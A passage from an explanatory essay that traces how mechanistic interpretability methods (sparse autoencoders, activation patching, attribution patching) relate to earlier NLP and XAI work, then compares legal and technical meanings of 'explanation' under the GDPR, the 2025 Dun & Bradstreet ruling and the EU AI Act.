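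In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. A control in which words had no consistent representation scored close to chance. This suggests the autoencoders were picking up patterns in the text itself. Even a random network represents the word "file" similarly each time, so an autoencoder can find a "file" direction that is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

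The scores did not capture a difference between the trained and random models. In the later layers of the trained models, the directions responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, most directions remained tied to one or a few words.

Mechanistic researchers had already tried this seven-year-old test. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the result. They found many directions for single words and others that made little sense, and concluded that training had produced a richer structure. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this. They also found that small random models scored relatively low, though the gap between random and trained models was narrower at larger sizes. But researchers did not routinely repeat the test as they moved to bigger models,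 including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024.

Vocabulary doesn't explain that omission well. Adebayo and colleagues described their method in ordinary terms, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the Adebayo paper among the growing criticisms of saliency maps at the time Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability". NLP researchers had learned the same lesson about probes from Zhang and Bowman in 2018. A researcher who wanted a random baseline could have found one in either literature without knowing any special terms.

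### Do the measures recognise real concepts?

Korznikov and colleagues made the problem more precise in 2026 by testing sparse autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this data, each with a dictionary of exactly the right size.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet one of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, which strictly limits the number of active directions for each data point, found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation. The best recovered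 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find rare but dangerous concepts in a model.

The team then trained autoencoders on real language models, for which nobody knows the right answer, and restricted what some of the autoencoders could learn. One version had to keep a dictionary of random directions, another had random rules for when each direction should be active, and a third could adjust its random directions only slightly. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 in a test of editing specific facts.

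The third version's directions could change more than "slightly" suggests. The rule required a cosine of at least 0.8 between the old and new directions, which allows a change of about 37 degrees. A direction could then have a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to its original direction, and training could set that component freely. All the handicapped versions could also still learn some of their other weights. The results therefore show that high scores are weak evidence that ordinary autoencoders have found what the model uses, but they don't prove that these autoencoders find nothing real.

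### Practical results and the return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders also disappointed in practical tests. Korznikov and colleagues cite two results from 2025. Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models' outputs, and found that simple alternatives beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks. For steering, just asking the model in the prompt also worked better than sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

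These comparisons favour the simpler methods in one respect, because training a probe requires knowing which concept to look for and having labelled examples of it, while a sparse autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody had thought of. But for a known concept, probes, which NLP researchers had been using since 2016, were a better choice. The mechanistic community already knew about probes, so terminology can't have hidden this option from them.

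By late 2026, some mechanistic researchers were reconsidering whether they needed a dictionary. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

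These findings weaken the case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for superposition. A neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative holds two concepts in one dimension. Elhage and colleagues counted similar pairs of opposite directions in their toy networks as superposition. A neuron could also represent one feature strongly and several others weakly, as many neurons in the toy networks did.

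It may also be possible to train networks whose neurons are easier to understand. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that limits how many neurons can be active at once. Another model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron. It got 86.6% right, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a conventional model that predicted text equally well (chance is 50%). The score for a conventional model of the same width was 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from limiting activity rather than adding neurons.

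This score is surprisingly good for an approach that Bricken and colleagues had abandoned in 2023, although they had only ruled out making every neuron represent a single concept. It may make the neurons look more interpretable than they are, because the descriptions came from the examples that activated them most strongly, and the new examples were also skewed towards strong activations. Bricken and colleagues had warned that many polysemantic neurons appear to have only one meaning when researchers look just at their strongest activations.

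Saphra and Wiegreffe cite earlier NLP work, from 2017 to 2020, that linked individual neurons in language models to sentiment, syntax and bias, often checking the results by changing the neurons' activations. By 2022, critics within NLP were arguing that researchers couldn't understand a large model by studying its neurons one at a time.

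## Causal tests of model components and their many names

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can find a pattern in a model's activations that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. NLP researchers were doing this by 2018. The most popular version, activation patching, now has at least five names, and the groups behind them mostly knew of one another's work. An influential guide briefly credited the wrong paper with the idea. Mechanistic researchers also took a year or more to apply known fixes to a fast approximation of patching, although the approximation's inventor already knew of one of the fixes.

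### How patching works

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer is "John". Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a language model carry this information. The model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, so the researcher measures the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The experiment takes three runs:

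1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations. The score is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the changed sentence. The score is −1.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the changed sentence again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its stored value from the clean run. The score is 2.

The patch has moved the score 3 points out of a possible 4:

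share recovered = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

The researcher then repeats the third run for every other activation of interest.

The choice of sentences limits what the experiment can find. Both sentences here need a name next, so patching can't show how the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word. The score can also mislead. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda describes a case where the clean and corrupted scores are equal and opposite, such as 3 and −3. A patch that merely makes the two names equally likely brings the score to 0, which counts as 50% recovered even though the patch supplied no information about the right answer.

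Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether a component is necessary for the right answer, whereas the first direction tests whether it is sufficient. The results can be opposite when two components work together:

| How the model uses two components | Patching one clean activation into the corrupted run | Patching one corrupted activation into the clean run |
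|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Restores the answer | Changes nothing |
| It needs both | Changes nothing | Breaks the answer |

### Versions of the same experiment

Two NLP papers from April 2020 introduced patching to research on neural networks, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. One of them, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), adapted mediation analysis from statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease the drug was meant to treat. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron in a language model as the mediator, the role aspirin plays in this example.

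They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it would have had for "man", which is activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They found that a small part of the network carried most of the effect. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the network is not linear.

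In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) swapped activations to test whether a model followed a specific algorithm. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance", so "not" reverses the relation. The algorithm looks up the relation between the two words and reverses it if "not" is present.

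At first, BERT, a language model from Google, did not account for the reversal caused by "not". It got 94.4% of examples without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. After further training on negated sentences, it scored 90.0% on negated sentences with word pairs absent from that training. It might still have reached these answers without following the program, so Geiger and colleagues looked for an activation that stored the relation between the words. If BERT followed the program, replacing this activation with one from an example with the opposite relation should flip the answer, whether or not the sentence contained "not". On large subsets of their data, BERT's answers after these swaps matched the program's. Researchers now call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

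In 2022, Meng and colleagues used "causal tracing" in the ROME paper to find where a model stores facts. They added random noise to the model's representation of certain words, such as "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored activations from a run without noise to see which ones brought back "Paris". With noise, the researcher doesn't have to write a second sentence that matches the first. But Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), warns that noise may push the activations outside their normal range and break the model in unexpected ways.

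Later that year, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed two extensions. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another, so it tests a connection rather than a component. Causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation of a behaviour by replacing everything that should not matter if the explanation is correct.

Scrubbing can test an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. One explanation is that an early component stores which word came before B, and a later component uses this information to predict B when A appears again. If so, the early component's activation could be replaced with one from any other text with an A in the same position, and the model should predict B about as well as before. A researcher makes all such replacements at once and measures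 how much of the model's performance remains.

| Name | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Separate direct and indirect effects |
| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | A comparison with a stated algorithm |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Corruption by noise, applied to factual knowledge |
| Path patching | Redwood Research, 2022 | Tests of connections between components |
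| Causal scrubbing | Redwood Research, 2022 | Random replacement of everything an explanation treats as irrelevant |

All of these methods move activations between runs, so that idea was not new in 2022. The extensions were more than new names, though, because researchers use them to answer different questions. Causal scrubbing and Geiger and colleagues' test are the most similar, since both check a whole explanation against the network. But Geiger and colleagues predicted how the output would change after a swap, while researchers using causal scrubbing predict that it will stay about the same.

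### Who got the credit

Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig and colleagues had used the technique two years earlier. A newcomer who followed the reference would have found the version that uses noise, and might have missed the earlier paper's distinction between direct and indirect effects.

Nanda quickly corrected the record in the 2023 article, where he named the work of Vig and colleagues as the earliest he had seen and explained that he had first come across the idea in the ROME paper. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also cite Vig and colleagues for the technique. Geiger and colleagues had cited that work in 2020, at most weeks after it appeared. The Geiger and Vig groups used different terms but both worked in NLP, which suggests that a new name is a small obstacle between researchers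 who follow the same literature.

The name "causal tracing" created a different problem because its meaning kept changing. In the 2022 guide, Nanda used it for the version with added noise. In 2023 he preferred to use it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, and "resample ablation" for the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists both terms as other names for activation patching in general. Nanda apologised for the confusion in both earlier pieces.

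Using one name for different methods matters more than having several names for one method. If a paper reports that causal tracing found an important component, a reader may not know which way the researchers patched. When either of two components is enough to produce a behavior, patching in one direction makes both look important, while patching in the other makes neither look important. Readers can check the methods section, but a survey that compares results by method name could easily miss the difference. Zhang and Nanda found little agreement on how to carry out patching, even among people who used the same term, and showed that choices such as the score and the type of corruption matter.

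### The return of gradients

Activation patching is slow because every patch needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens (words or parts of words). Testing each head separately at every position in a 100-token text takes 120,000 runs.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient, taken here with respect to an activation instead of the input:

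estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient in the corrupted run

If a neuron's activation is 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.8 in the clean run, and the gradient is 5, the estimated change is (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3. That would match the actual rise from −1 to 2 in the example above. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every activation, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs. Nanda estimates that this makes it about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example.

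Nanda began this project at Anthropic in early 2022 and credits Olah with suggesting gradients. Olah distinguished mechanistic work from saliency maps, many of which use gradients, but he was evidently still willing to borrow gradients from that older research.

The distinction survived in surveys of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) puts gradient methods in a separate "attributional" category and contrasts them with the causal approach of mechanistic research. A month before that review appeared, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published an improved form of attribution patching in *AtP* (2024). Taken literally, the review's categories would wrongly place this gradient-based method outside mechanistic research.

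Most of the formula for attribution patching was old. A common XAI method multiplies each input by its gradient, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classes attribution patching as the same technique applied to a model's components. Nanda acknowledges that researchers had already applied attribution to hidden activations. One of his variants is even closer to the XAI method, since it multiplies attention weights by their gradients and doesn't use a corrupted sentence.

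Nanda's main addition was to use gradients to predict the result of a particular patch. A researcher can easily test this estimate by carrying out the patch and comparing the results. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution scores for inputs depend on a reference, such as a black image or the average input, and that there is usually no definite answer to which of two methods is correct. In attribution patching, the other sentence supplies the reference.

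### Saturation

Gradients describe only small changes, which is a problem when a component has already reached its maximum effect. Suppose the output depends on an activation a as follows:

f(a) = min(a, 1)

Suppose the output rises with a component's activation, a, until the output reaches 1, and then stays flat. Let a be 2 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run. Patching in the clean value changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient at 2, which is 0, so it gives an estimate of 0 for a component that controls the whole output.

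In the opposite direction, the method overestimates the effect. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect of moving a from 0 to 2 is 2, but the output rises by only 1. Nanda considered this error less serious because he meant attribution patching as a quick filter. A researcher who then patches the highest-scoring components will discover the overestimate, but will probably never look again at a component that scored 0.

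XAI researchers had described saturation and proposed remedies by 2017. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient between the two values in place of the gradient at one end:

effect = (new value − old value) × average gradient along the way

The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path from 2 to 0 and 1 for the second half, so it averages ½. The estimate is −2 × ½ = −1, which is correct. In practice, a researcher samples a few points. Here, four evenly spaced points (1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25) give the right answer but require four gradient calculations instead of one.

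DeepLIFT directly compares the change in output with the change in input. In this example, it divides −1 by −2 to get ½, then multiplies ½ by the change in a to get the same −1. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients when the changes are small.

When several components change together, neither remedy is guaranteed to give the same answer as patching. Suppose the output is min(a + b, 1), and both activations go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has an effect of 1. If a and b rise together, the output stops growing halfway, and integrated gradients gives each of them ½. Those shares add up to the total change, a property that XAI researchers call completeness. Moving one activation at a time better predicts the effect of a single patch, but it takes more computing.

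A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output score and divides it among the components of each earlier layer in turn, following rules that keep the total the same. Its value for circuits depends heavily on those rules. Sarpong and Commey point out that in simple networks without constants, a basic version gives the same result as multiplying inputs by gradients. That version would therefore not improve on attribution patching in those networks.

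Some steps in language models are harder to approximate with gradients. One of them, LayerNorm, rescales a list of activations to a standard size. If we ignore its other operations, it divides (3, 4) by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If a patch replaces (3, 4) with (−3, −4), the result flips to (−0.6, −0.8). But slightly stretching or shrinking the original list doesn't change the result, so the gradient in that direction is 0 and attribution patching again predicts no effect. Nanda suggested treating the length as fixed at 5, which gives exactly the right change in this case.

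In his tests on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was a good approximation for individual attention heads and most layers, but a poor one for one early layer and for the residual stream, the running total that all layers share. Patching the residual stream replaces a lot of information at once, which makes errors from saturation and rescaling more likely.

### How long the remedies took

Researchers searching for circuits adopted integrated gradients in 2024. Relevance patching, which replaces ordinary gradients with relevance propagation, followed in 2025. Both remedies were at least seven years old by then, but researchers could not have applied them to attribution patching before it existed. Counting from Nanda's article, the delay was about one year for integrated gradients and two for relevance propagation.

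In 2023, Nanda discussed saturation by that name, called integrated gradients his favourite gradient method, and wrote that it "easily transfers to model internals", though he hadn't seen anyone use it to approximate patching. So ignorance of XAI doesn't explain the first delay. He described the project as incomplete and hoped others would take it up. A filter that took little compute may have been good enough at first, especially if researchers planned to check its results with real patches.

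Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that a simple method based on attribution patching did better than all existing automated methods for finding circuits, including those that used real patches. They presented the paper at the BlackboxNLP workshop, so at least this work crossed between the communities.

Kramár and colleagues found two kinds of failure that made attribution patching miss important components, and changed the method to reduce both. In their comparison, the original version beat every other fast approximation they tried, and the corrected version did even better. They also developed a way to limit the probability that important components remain undetected, which is useful to anyone using the method as a filter.

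The overlap in vocabulary can still mislead people who know both fields. In their table of equivalent methods, Zhang and colleagues put integrated gradients in the same row as "attribution path patching", which Nanda described in 2023. Integrated gradients follows a path between two inputs, while path patching follows one between two components of the network. Nanda's method still uses the gradient at a single point, so it is just as vulnerable to saturation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions of a path can differ, but someone reading the table could still wrongly conclude that mechanistic researchers had adopted integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation by 2023.

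### What a successful patch proves

Running a real patch avoids the errors of estimating its effect with gradients, but the result can still mislead. Suppose part of a model holds two numbers, c and d. The number c is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later part of the model uses it. The output depends on d, but d is always 0 for these sentences, so neither number helps the model choose the name.

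If a researcher patches both numbers, the corrupted (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0) and the output correctly stays the same. But many researchers patch only one direction, which they think represents the concept. If they choose the diagonal, where c and d rise together, they must add 1 to each number to match the clean run along it, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). Because d is now 1, the patch switches on a pathway that the model wasn't using, and the output changes. The researcher may then conclude that the diagonal stores the name.

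Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of illusion can arise when researchers patch part of an activation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, treat it as one example of a wider problem. Researchers who use patching to claim that a circuit causes a behaviour assume that they have found all the relevant pathways, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one, and that their score measures the behaviour they care about. Lin and Liu want authors to list such assumptions in a separate section, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

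Two audits support the proposal. In the first, one person coded ten well-known papers. None had a separate section on assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five treated a good test score, such as a large effect from a patch, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three others partly did.

In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers, seeing only their titles, abstracts and publication details. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a test score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. Again they found no separate section on assumptions, but they couldn't tell whether the full papers contained one. The smaller audit is better evidence on this point, though it can't show how common the problem is because Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately.

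The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper stated its assumptions had a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When another person recoded the papers, agreement with the earlier result was only 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement shows how unclear the papers are. It could equally show that the categories were hard to apply, particularly to abstracts.

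Some of their individual criticisms are unfair or mistaken. They complain that Wang and colleagues, who published a circuit for the John and Mary task, never responded to the concern about dormant pathways, but the paper they give as an example of that concern came out a year after the circuit was published. They also write that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2, but the model was a much smaller one with a single layer.

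Their comparison with economics also needs qualifying. Economists must state assumptions partly because they can't observe what the same person would have earned with and without a university degree. As Vig and colleagues had explained in 2020, researchers can run the same model on the same sentence both with and without a change. They can therefore measure a patch's effect without assumptions, but they still need assumptions to conclude that the model normally uses the component in that way. That inference leaves less to assume than the economists' does, but it produced the illusion.

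Under the stricter rule for settling disagreements, the audit found that only two of the seven activation patching papers used a test score in place of assumptions, compared with all six sparse autoencoder papers. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about illusions have made researchers who use patching more careful. With so few papers, this is only a plausible guess, but it fits the rest of the history, in which researchers read and corrected work on their own method fairly quickly.

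Lin and Liu do not cite Vig and colleagues, who had brought the formal language of causal inference to language models six years earlier. They also cite no research on feature attribution, where Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting assumptions in the same year. That checklist covers matters such as the reference and the path between inputs, but it excludes mechanistic interpretability. Someone who makes a causal claim from attribution patching would need both lists, because the gradient might be a poor estimate of the patch's effect, and even the patch's true effect might not reflect how the model normally works.

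## What "explanation" means in law and in computer science

In EU law, "explanation" and "transparency" mostly refer to information that helps people find out whether a decision was lawful and what would change it. Someone whose loan application a model has rejected usually wants this kind of information. Computer scientists often use the same words for properties of a model, and researchers who patch activations want to know what the model computes. XAI researchers have long cited the law as a reason for their work, but they seldom cite legal scholarship.

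### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consists of binding articles and a preamble of numbered recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but don't bind anyone. Four passages matter here:

- Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that makes important decisions about people by machine to tell them so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".
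- Article 15 lets people request the same information.
- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, people can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
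- Recital 71 lists these safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

Only Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions an explanation. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman derived a right to one by combining the articles. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, and preferred the term "right to be informed". They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. An organisation that informs people under Article 13 hasn't yet decided anything about them, so it can only describe the system in general, and Article 15 uses the same words.

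Selbst and Powles replied the same year that "meaningful information about the logic involved" amounts to a right to explanation, whatever people call it. In their view, information is meaningful only if it helps someone exercise other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations differ much. If a lender publishes its whole scoring system, any applicant can work out why they were rejected. This argument works well for a simple points system but less well for a neural network, whose complete description would be useless to almost any applicant.

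Other scholars doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) summarise the debate in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*. Edwards and Veale feared that organisations could get away with poor decisions by supplying an explanation, even one nobody could use to challenge the outcome. Bayamlıoğlu thought the right to contest a decision should determine what people are told. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that XAI researchers kept using the right to explanation to justify their designs while lawyers were still arguing about whether it existed.

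Part of this dispute was about whether "meaningful information" means the same as "explanation". The answer determined whether a rejected applicant could demand reasons afterwards.

### The ruling of February 2025

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, eventually took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified only as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as a poor risk.

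Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. This made the refusal harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law by not explaining itself properly. The firm still provided nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the judgment.

CK went back to court, and the court appointed an expert to decide what she should receive. The expert said the firm should give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

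An engineer would probably call this transparent, since CK could recalculate her score from the list. The Court of Justice, however, held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", even if the system is complicated.

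According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must also be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how. The court suggests that it might be clear enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

The ruling settled the main dispute against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. The judges used the non-binding recital to interpret the binding article. They reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, so the information must enable them to understand those reasons.

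The judges also had to deal with differences between the language versions of Article 15. The Dutch and Portuguese texts require useful information, the Romanian text relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish texts important information. The English "meaningful" can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary rather than choosing one version. XAI researchers have no equivalent authority to settle what their terms mean, although lawyers waited almost nine years after the GDPR's adoption for this ruling.

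Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases, but the Court of Justice ruled out any blanket exemption. An organisation that wants to protect a secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to pass on. The Court of Justice also left the Vienna court to decide exactly what CK should get.

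The phrase "actually applied" could be a problem for popular XAI methods. A LIME explanation, for example, may be concise and intelligible, but it only approximates what the system did. The judgment doesn't address approximations, so their legal status is uncertain.

### Two articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by Annex I.

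Article 13 is about the organisations that use such systems, called deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The maker must supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

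Under this wording, a maker might be able to comply mainly through good documentation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) read a similarly worded draft that way in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, concluding that it required transparency but arguably not an explanation in the computer scientist's sense.

In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and argue that the resulting legal risk will deter investment. The effect on investment is a prediction, since Article 13 doesn't apply yet. They have a point about the wording, because Article 13 lists information for explaining an output separately from information for interpreting it but doesn't define the difference.

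Their own definitions show how hard this is to fix. They define "transparency" in one place as all the ways a system conveys the meaning of its results, and in another as people without technical training being able to understand the system's internal mechanisms. A plain summary of a result would contribute to the first kind but could leave a reader with no idea how the system works.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by a decision have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose a program scores job applicants, and a manager rejects everyone below 50 unless they have a professional licence. Telling a rejected applicant this, along with their score, would describe the program's role but not how it calculated the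 score. The courts would have to decide whether that is enough.

| Provision | Who receives information | Main content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | People subject to certain automated decisions | The logic involved and its consequences | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using high-risk systems | How to interpret the output and use it properly | December 2027 or August 2028 |
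| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026, at least formally |

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

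The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still gives its date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then.

The right may also have limited practical effect, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. The right probably matters most when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions.

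BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the 2025 ruling should also determine what Article 86 means. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and in both the explanation helps people exercise other rights. BEUC wants explanations to help people spot violations of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, but feature attribution would rarely reveal whether anyone had supervised the system.

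The law could still change. White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that EU lawmakers were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

### The transparency gap

Gyevnar and colleagues use the term "transparency gap" for the difference between legal and technical thinking. They argue that transparency in the AI Act is a means to other ends, such as accountability and human rights, whereas in XAI it is a property of an algorithm and an end in itself. They were writing about the draft Act, but the contrast also fits the 2025 ruling. The expert in the case asked what CK would need to reproduce the calculation, while the Court of Justice asked what she would need to contest the result.

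An explanation can serve more than one purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish between a trustworthy system, which gives people good reason to accept its output, and an accountable one, which lets them assign blame when the output is wrong. A heat map on an X-ray might help a doctor decide whether to trust a diagnosis. A court deciding who was responsible for a mistake would probably want to know who had tested the system, on which patients, and whether anyone had warned the doctor.

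Gyevnar and colleagues think agreeing on definitions would help only a little. They compare transparency with causation, which scientists use to describe events and lawyers use to assign responsibility. Lawyers can't simply adopt the scientific meaning, because not everything that contributes to an accident makes someone liable for it. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore conclude that some misunderstanding between the fields is inevitable, and that XAI researchers should learn to anticipate how lawyers will interpret their terms.

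Gyevnar and colleagues still want clearer definitions of transparency, interpretability and explainability, along with some practical changes, such as assessing an XAI tool and the system it explains as one product. Many XAI tools meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so regulators might otherwise treat the two as separate products. They also want XAI researchers to explain how the properties of a dataset affect a system, since the Act has strict requirements for data.

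This contrast oversimplifies both fields. DARPA's XAI programme wanted explanations that helped users make decisions, so at least some XAI researchers have treated explanation as a means. Bordt and colleagues found that EU legislation can be read as treating explainability either as one route to transparency or as a goal in itself.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are probably the XAI method most closely connected to the law. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed them in 2017 with the computer scientist Chris Russell. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what they would need to change to get a better one. They thought organisations should offer such explanations whether or not the GDPR required them, and could do so without revealing how the model works.

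Finding a counterfactual is an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model's score, and y′ the score needed for approval. The aim is to find new data, x′, that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second measures how far the new data are from the old. The number λ sets the balance between them, and raising it forces the score closer to the target.

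Suppose a bank uses the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 scores 8 − 9 = −1. The weights are 2 and −3, so the shortest straight-line route to a score of 0 is

1 ÷ (2² + 3²) × (2, −3) ≈ (0.15, −0.23)

The bank can tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned about €1,500 more and owed about €2,300 less. It can do this without revealing the formula, and this is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

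The answer depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the changes, the smallest total comes from leaving income alone and reducing debt by 0.33, or about €3,300. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell preferred a measure of this kind because it tends to favour explanations that change few things at once, but they first divided each change by how much that quantity typically varies between people. If income typically varies by 2 and debt by only 0.5, an income rise of 0.5 counts as 0.25, while the reduction in debt counts as 0.67. The explanation then becomes that the applicant should have earned €5,000 more. All three explanations are true of the same decision.

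### When the bank chooses the explanation

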